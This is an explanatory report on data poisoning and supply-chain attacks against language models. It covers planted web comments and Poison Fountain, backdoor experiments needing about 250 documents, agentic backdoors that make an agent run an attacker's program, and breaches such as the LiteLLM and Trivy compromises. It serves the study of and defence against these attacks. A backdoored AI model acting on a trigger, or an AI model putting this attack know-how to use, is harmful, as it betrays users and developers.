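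The first stage is the weakest part of the estimate, because a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a larger sample, the researchers found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the overall rate would drop from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Some sites also run spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved copy of the page. The researchers posted comments on their own test installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but for ethical reasons they didn't try it on real sites.

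The later stages vary between developers. Commercial laboratories may crawl differently and use stricter filters, and some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting and found that it preserved 65.3% of planted claims that one product or company was better than another. In planted examples of harmful answers, it preserved the content 70% of the time but the trigger phrase only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting would therefore remove many backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters but leave most ordinary propaganda in place.

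A developer could also remove comments during text extraction, which would close this route but discard useful discussion. The site's owner could lower the first number by requiring an account or limiting how fast people can post.

Advertising, another possible route into training sets, failed at the extraction stage, even though anyone can pay a network to place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. A web page normally contains only an empty slot for an advertisement, which a script fills after the page opens in a browser. Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts. Graf and colleagues found that, of more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 93% were empty and none contained a text advertisement.

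They then reopened 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, which consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code rather than anything an advertiser wrote. The separation of frames exists for browser security, but it also happens to protect training data quite well.

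### What taking over websites could add

To get n planted documents into a training set, an attacker has to try about n ÷ p pages, where p is the overall chance of inclusion. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents, which was enough to install a backdoor in an earlier experiment. At the rate in the table, that takes 250 ÷ 0.00134, or about 186,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages.

As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose the attacker has taken over the websites and can alter every page they try. The first stage's success rate then rises from 3.4% to 100%, and the number of pages they need to try falls to 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. This assumes that altered page text survives extraction and filtering as often as comments do. Page text might survive more often, since extraction programs are designed to keep a page's main text, but Graf and colleagues measured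 only comments.

On these figures, hacking cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 29. That exaggerates its value, because an attacker who can't hack can skip pages without a comment box. If all the remaining pages accepted comments, about 6,300 posts would again be enough, and hacking would save no attempts.

The main advantage of taking over sites is that an attacker can also tamper with the 96.6% of pages where the researchers found no comments, including pages on subjects where a comment would look out of place. The attacker can rewrite the main text and remove anything that contradicts the new version, without having to get past moderators. A single break-in can also expose many pages. Common Crawl's July 2026 archive averages about 64 pages per registered domain, so tampering with 6,300 pages would mean taking over roughly 100 average sites. If one in ten attempted break-ins succeeded,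 the attacker would have to try about 1,000 sites. A flaw in widely used publishing software could make that much easier, since the same method would work on many of them.

Carlini and colleagues left website break-ins out of their study, noting that these would only raise an attacker's success rate. In the case of the router page, someone who stole the hobbyist's password could do everything the buyer of an expired domain could do, without waiting for the domain to expire.

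### Poison that crawlers have already collected

Some website owners already use tools that feed misleading text to crawlers, mostly to protest against AI companies taking material from the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the output of these tools. *Crawler tarpits*, such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap a crawler in an endless maze of computer-generated pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain, a service that owners can connect to their sites, supplies text and program code with deliberate mistakes. Owners use these tools on their own sites, so no hacking is involved.

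The researchers found eight addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving such material, and looked them up in Common Crawl's six monthly archives from January to June 2026. The archives contained tool output from three of the eight, totaling 564 different documents. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The other 550 were tarpit pages, mostly gibberish that wasn't written to teach a model anything in particular. All three addresses belonged to the tools' developers, so the count is weak evidence of how often crawlers collect poison from other sites.

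The total of 564 also leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites.

The researchers also found one page from the Nepenthes maze in FineWeb, a published training dataset built from Common Crawl. They searched two of the crawls that went into FineWeb, covering more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had collected 36 of the maze's pages in those two crawls. In the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3% of archived maze pages got through, which would be about one page out of 36. Poison Fountain appeared in December 2025, too late for a version of FineWeb that ends with the June 2025 crawl.

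The results for program code are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1,000 code samples directly from Poison Fountain and ran them through the published filters of StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The filters kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing software. Three people checked 164 of the Poison Fountain samples by hand and found 66.5% defective. Of the checked samples that passed the filters, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the proportion. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their data. At least one other tool already automates such uploads.

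### Why the filters miss false content

One of the defective programs was supposed to save a list if the list existed and record an empty entry if it didn't, but the two instructions were swapped. The program was still valid code with normal names and layout, and StarCoder2's filters check features like these. To find the mistake, a filter would have to infer the program's purpose and test whether the code achieved it.

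The same problem arises with prose. One sample was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Rules about sentence length, repetition or punctuation can't catch the error, because the false sentence looks like a true one. A filter would have to check the name against an outside source, and do the same for every factual claim in billions of documents.

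Filters remove some of the poisoned prose, but for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues tried the filters of three well-known datasets on Poison Fountain's text. DCLM's kept 0.1%, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. The low figures for DCLM and FineWeb are not evidence that their filters detect poisoning, because the same filters kept only 0.2% and 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's text resembles. Most of the poisoned text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and documentation full of numbers and symbols breaks that rule whether or not it is true.

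The researchers built their own tarpit page of computer-generated nonsense and changed one feature at a time to test how much form affects filtering. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended with normal punctuation and 16.4% when they didn't.

Quality filters that are trained models did no better. One that scores pages for educational value gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for real web pages from FineWeb. It had learned to recognise the style of educational writing, which Poison Fountain imitates. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with other attacks. They compared examples from three published poisoning attacks with clean versions of the same material, and the filters' acceptance rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

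Language models did not work well as content checkers in this study. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92, while the models agreed with the humans at between 0.16 and 0.57.

For now, the researchers suggest that developers also use public reports of where these tools are running, since Reddit users had disclosed all three of the captured addresses. Blocking those addresses would have kept out all 564 documents. Public reports wouldn't help against an attacker who had secretly taken over a reputable website, because they would have no reason to disclose it.

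## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a certain share to change a model, and one earlier experiment poisoned 0.1%. For a large model, that means hundreds of millions of tokens, so attacks seemed likely to become impractical as datasets grew.

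### The 250-document result

The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

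The backdoor was a simple one in which the trigger made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could check for it during training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study this way, because it shows up only after developers have taught the model to refuse them.

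To detect gibberish, they used *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers gave each model 300 openings from real documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, since the text was noticeably worse at that point. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

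The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 260 billion for the largest (13 billion parameters). The poisoned documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and about 0.00016% of the largest model's. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% used in the earlier experiment.

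| Model size | Tokens read | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

### Why extra clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor

Each training step adjusts the model to predict a small batch of text slightly better. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it, while the poisoned documents all train the same response. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor even though it read, on average, about a billion tokens between poisoned documents, compared with 48 million for the smallest model. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any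 forgetting caused by the extra clean text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish the mechanism.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned samples, in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

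The figure of 250 is specific to one experiment. In another Pythia test, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 samples, all poisoned, to work well.

The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger crawl gives an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed hardly changes. The 250-document target in the previous section comes from this experiment, but the planted comments in that section were much shorter than 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them might well be too few. The documents also have to get through the filters, and gibberish is easily lost along the way. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages.

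These models also differ greatly from current ones. The model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* was trained on about 80 times as many tokens as the largest of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor that produces gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

### Fine-tuning needs even fewer examples

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

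For the version that switched to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a formula in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. With their coefficients, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about five, although they caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

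The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The *learning rate* controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attacker needed 90 poisoned ones at the lowest rate tested, but only 20 at a rate 16 times as high. An attacker who can't see or change this setting can't know exactly how many poisoned examples they need.

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker can't poison it by posting comments on a public website. But outside contractors often write it, and an attacker could pose as a contractor or steal one's password. If a contractor's account can submit a hundred examples, these results suggest that one stolen password could let an attacker install a backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the public web.

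### General damage does depend on the share

Dilution works much better against an attacker who just wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with different shares of poison. The poison was either gibberish or text that switched from English to French. They also trained matching models on clean text alone, then compared how well the poisoned and clean models predicted ordinary text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

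Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, so 0.05 means a 5% rise. ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much diluting the poisoned data reduces the damage. If the poisoned share falls to a tenth of its earlier value, Δ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value when a is 2, but only to a tenth when a is 1.

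Halder and colleagues found exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time, which was surprising because smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2. In that theory, the model's error on clean text is like the height of a bowl, with the fully trained model at the bottom. Poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. The bowl is nearly flat near the bottom, so a small move barely raises the error, which grows with the square of the distance and therefore with ε².

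If a model has a single parameter, h is the curvature of the bowl, g is the strength of the poison's pull, and ε is the poisoned share of the data, then the poison moves the model by εg/h. This raises the error by ½h × (εg/h)², which equals ε²g²/(2h), so doubling the poisoned share quadruples the damage. A model that stops training before it reaches the bottom is still on a slope, where the damage grows in direct proportion to the share. The exponent on the share is 2 at the bottom and 1 on the slope, so neither case produces a fractional exponent.

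*Heavy-tailed* data can. In such data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but a looser limit lets poison pull harder. Suppose the limit is τ, the loss of clean information shrinks as τ^(−β), and the poison's pull grows as ε × τ^γ. The two balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point both are proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and the error depends on the square of this, so

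a = 2β/(β+γ)

If β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1. With lighter tails, β is larger and the exponent approaches 2. The smooth argument fails because the best limit changes with the amount of poisoned data.

Nobody sets such a limit by hand when training a language model. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping after a finite time has a similar effect, because training adjusts the model last in the directions that change the error least. They have exact proofs only for a much simpler statistical model, and they say the assumptions connecting it to language models still need support. Even in the simple model, the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case it was 1 with ample data and 0.5 without.

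They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small shares. If the law did hold with an exponent of 1, a share of 0.00016% would do about 6,000 times less general damage than a share of 1%. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss damage that small. On eight standard tests, one of the poisoned Pythia models from Souly and colleagues scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

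### Teaching a model to prefer one company

Propaganda aims to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so it needs no trigger or gibberish. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company. They used 40 as poison, repeating them to reach the desired share of the training data, and kept 20 for testing.

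The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Each test question compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poisoned data gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company 52% to 55% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, that rose to between 71% and 74%.

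Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the text each model read. Their larger models read more text, so the results can also be compared by the number of poisoned tokens. At a share of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model read about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 18.6 points. At 0.01%, the 709-million-parameter model read about 2.8 million, and its preference shifted by 17.6 points. With a tenth as much poison, the smaller model's preference shifted by 9.5 points and the larger model's by 11.1. Similar amounts of poison had similar effects despite the tenfold difference in share, which fits the findings on backdoors.

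The researchers then fine-tuned the models on unpoisoned examples of helpful and safe answers, a step called *instruction tuning*. The table shows the shift towards the attacker's company before and after this step, compared with clean models of the same size that had the same training.

| Model size | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
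| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The larger models lost most of the bias. The difference between the last two rows probably means little, because a point or two could easily be noise with so few test questions. The poison in this table looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could spot. Poison without speaker labels worked almost as well before tuning, but after tuning it had practically no effect on the two largest models. On this evidence, planting product propaganda in comments looks like a poor way to influence a large chatbot, even if the comments reach the training set.

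### Whether later training removes the poison

Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues installed. The German-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly with more clean training. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost nothing on Pythia. This test was favourable to the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, while a developer unaware of the backdoor could correct it only by luck.

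Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and got a much more worrying result. Their backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents in three stages: training on example answers, then on people's preferences between answers, and finally on tasks that a computer could check.

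The researchers tested two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request, and a rare string that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, reasoning that a real attacker would get many chances. Success rates for a single try are much lower.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries |
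|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

These are averages of three training runs, and the runs could differ a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

Training on clean data made this backdoor more effective. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command for 30% of requests with the ordinary trigger before agent training, and for 92% after the first stage. The other two stages hardly changed the rate. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

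In these experiments the larger models retained more of the poisoned behavior, whereas with product preferences they retained less. One possible reason is that the clean agent training never paired the trigger with a safe response, so nothing in it contradicted the backdoor. Instruction tuning, by contrast, changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a product preference shows up. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies put both kinds of poison through the same training.

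The attack also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger on the largest model, running each version once. The success rate over 32 tries fell from 20% in the matching run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data), still ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The researchers attributed the slight rise to chance.

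The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. At the same 0.1% share, two ways of writing them gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share.

An attacker who breaks into a developer's systems could avoid some of the clean training by adding poison at a later stage, but this doesn't always help. In the Llama experiments, putting 100 or more poisoned examples at the very end of fine-tuning worked well when the learning rate stayed constant. It worked much less well when the rate fell steadily towards zero, because the last steps barely changed the model. Spreading the examples through the whole dataset worked in both cases, but requires access before fine-tuning begins.

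## How compromised packages, model files and servers expose the pipeline

An attacker who wants to poison a model late in training needs access to the developer's own systems. During 2026, criminals broke into several companies that make tools or data for AI developers, often using stolen credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). The companies reported that credentials and data were stolen. None of these break-ins is publicly known to have changed a model.

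### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

A software package runs with the permissions of the person or program that installs it, so whoever controls a popular package can run code on thousands of machines. On machine-learning teams, those machines often hold the credentials for datasets and checkpoints.

The March 2026 campaign began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new release, on the same systems that hold their publishing credentials, so a tampered copy is well placed to steal those credentials.

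Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also hijacked 76 of the 77 version labels for the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds.

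By moving existing version labels, the attackers spread their code more quietly than they could have by releasing a new version. A version label on GitHub is a pointer that its owner can move, so projects that had used the same trusted version for years received the attackers' code. Projects that requested the add-on by its hash kept getting the original. The malicious code collected credentials and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

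The Trivy team found the attack in about three hours, but Aqua Security lists the add-on as unsafe for almost 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers got back in, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal code public. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua considers the label plausible but warns that it could be a false flag.

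Trivy's users included LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, bypassing the project's usual release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the attack is believed to be linked to Trivy, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the tampered scanner had exposed an access token. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

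Stolen credentials also let the attackers publish more malicious packages, which stole more credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises to a worm in JavaScript packages, to tampering with another security scanner (KICS), and to two malicious releases of the Telnyx package on 27 March.

Estimates of how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available and how often they were downloaded differ widely. LiteLLM reported that they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. The two download counts are compatible if Hnyk's covers only part of the period. PyPI's figures seem safer to use because PyPI runs the index and carried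 out the quarantine.

None of these figures is a count of victims, since one company can account for many downloads if its automated builds fetch a fresh copy every time they run. Automation also explains why the numbers grew so fast. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations simply took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its components, was unaffected.

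By August, the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock were reporting stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and Amazon Web Services. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* also gives CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 compromised build pipelines. That is more than three times PyPI's download count, so the figure may include victims of the tampered Trivy or may not be a count of separate machines. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the keys and found that they still worked almost five months after the theft.

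### What happened to Mercor's training data

Of the known victims, Mercor worked most closely with training data. It hires experts to write and evaluate material for AI developers, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) acknowledges that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. (The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which is a description of Trivy.)

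It is still unclear whether the intruder took customers' training data. In April, Fortune described reports of stolen customer datasets as unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI was investigating whether its own training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have more than four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor had not confirmed the claim.

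Mercor (2026) announced the end of its investigation on 25 June. It found a "very limited" effect on customer information, partly because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. The announcement doesn't mention training data. Mercor adds that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in the preceding months. That is hard to reconcile with the headline in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) that the breach "cost it Meta", unless Meta had returned by then or Mercor doesn't count it as a frontier lab.

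The public evidence shows only that the intruder could read and copy files. The ability to edit them would have added another risk, because fewer than a hundred poisoned examples can be enough to install a backdoor during fine-tuning, and six days would have been plenty of time to add that many to a customer's dataset. A developer would still have had to train on the edited copy.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

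LiteLLM's users received another malicious release on 21 October, this time because of a mistake at the company itself. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes the mistake in detail. In May, someone had published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's platform for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

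An attacker used the key on 10 October. The platform stored a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. That token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, although an account with much narrower permissions would have been enough. The attacker took the token and gained control of every repository the company had on GitHub.

The attacker then collected two engineers' tokens. Normally, a release needs approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though less discreetly.

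The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. Wiz compared this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

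The attacker's behaviour inside LiteLLM's systems fits the same commercial motive. Wang reports that the attacker mainly looked for keys to the services that run models. These keys can be used or sold immediately, whereas a poisoned model benefits the attacker only if someone deploys it and the attacker has a use for its behaviour. This motive may explain the lack of known tampering better than any technical obstacle.

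### Miasma and Microsoft's repositories

In June 2026, attackers used a worm called Miasma to plant malware in Microsoft code repositories. The Hacker News (2026) describes Miasma as a variant of a worm that TeamPCP released publicly in mid-May. Such worms steal a developer's credentials and use them to publish infected code under that developer's name, which exposes the next set of developers. Miasma had already spread through Red Hat packages, where it carried authentic signatures.

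GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the attack. Several contained versions of Durable Task, a Microsoft tool for running long jobs, which attackers had also compromised a month earlier. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) attributes the second attack to credentials that nobody replaced after the first. The security researcher Paul McCarty inferred the same cause from the overlap between the two incidents, but called it only plausible.

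404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* describes malware that targeted people who use AI to write code. Researchers cited in the article said it would steal a developer's credentials when the developer opened an infected repository in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The attackers only needed to control files in a repository that developers trusted.

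GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, but some may have been clean, so that number may overstate the scale of the incident. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that Microsoft restored the repositories after a review. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*, Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded affected content. The malware's known purpose was again to steal credentials.

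### Model files that run code

Loading a malicious model checkpoint can run an attacker's code, even though a model's parameters are just numbers. Many checkpoints use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call functions elsewhere on the computer, including ones that start other programs. The instructions run as soon as someone loads the file. The model may work perfectly afterwards, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

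This gives the attacker much the same access as a malicious package would. The code runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, perhaps on a training machine that can reach the company's datasets and other checkpoints.

Safer formats remove the instructions. Safetensors, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores the numbers with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block, so the loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. PyTorch still reads pickle files, but since early 2025 it has by default accepted only a restricted set of instructions. These measures protect well against code hidden in a file, but some models also need their own program code to run, and a user who accepts that code is still trusting its author.

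By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and flagged about 51,700 models as having unsafe or suspicious content. The number of malicious models is probably much smaller, because legitimate models can also contain unusual instructions that get flagged.

A high download count is also not good evidence that a model is safe. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a fake OpenAI repository that delivered malware to Windows machines and recorded about 244,000 downloads before its removal. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, suspects that the attackers inflated the count to make the repository look popular.

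An attacker can also change a model's parameters without adding malicious code, and a safer file format doesn't protect against that. Researchers regularly publish models altered this way, which shows that it can be done. The attacker's problem is getting someone to use the altered file.

Attackers can distribute a tampered model through an abandoned account name, because software often finds a model by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a dental-imaging model whose developers delete their account. Someone else registers the account name and uploads a tampered model under the old model name, which puts every program that still refers to it at risk. Lapsed web domains in image datasets create the same weakness, and checking hashes helps protect against both.

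### Exposed and vulnerable servers

Companies usually run their AI models on servers that accept requests over a network. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints, the network addresses that receive these requests, open to the internet. Only 2% of them had HTTP authentication, a login check on the web connection itself, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026).

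Not all of the other 98% are open to takeover. A server can accept a connection from anyone and still require a key before it runs the model, and a test of whether it accepts connections would not detect that requirement. Internet scans also tend to pick up test machines and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The count is therefore better evidence of careless setup than of how many models an outsider could control.

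The functions a server exposes also affect what an outsider can do. If the server only answers questions, an outsider can use the model at the owner's expense and test adversarial inputs on it. Some serving programs also accept commands to add, replace or delete models over the same connection, so an outsider could give every user a different model without breaking into anything.

Flaws in the serving software can give an outsider the same power over even a carefully configured server. In August 2025, Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's program for serving models, that together let someone without a login take over the server. Wiz warned that an attacker could then steal the model, read the data passing through it or manipulate its answers. Wiz demonstrated the takeover and based its warning about answers on the access a takeover provides. Nvidia has fixed the flaws.

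*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches at Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the first, discovered by Fireworks on 6 October 2026, a financially motivated group took billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. Later that month, an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

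In the second incident, the intruder also ran an unauthorised program on those machines. Running programs on a machine that holds datasets or models could let an attacker change them, depending on the permissions. The losses Fireworks reported were all thefts, including internal data, payment records and AI datasets. The stolen datasets could still help a later attack on a model, because someone who knows what a customer trains on can write poisoned examples that blend in with the real data.

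### Changing a model through its hardware

When a server starts a model, it copies the parameters from the checkpoint file into memory. Checking the file's hash before loading can't detect later changes to the copy in memory. Anyone who controls the operating system or the *firmware*, the built-in software that runs a computer's components, may be able to change the parameters in memory while the file on disk stays intact.

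*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises a report by the security firm Eclypsium on how attackers could tamper with the infrastructure that runs a model. The report lists layers that control a running model, including memory controllers and the management processors that administrators use to operate a server remotely. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium suggests that a subtle change could make a model recommend unsafe software packages or write code with a particular weakness.

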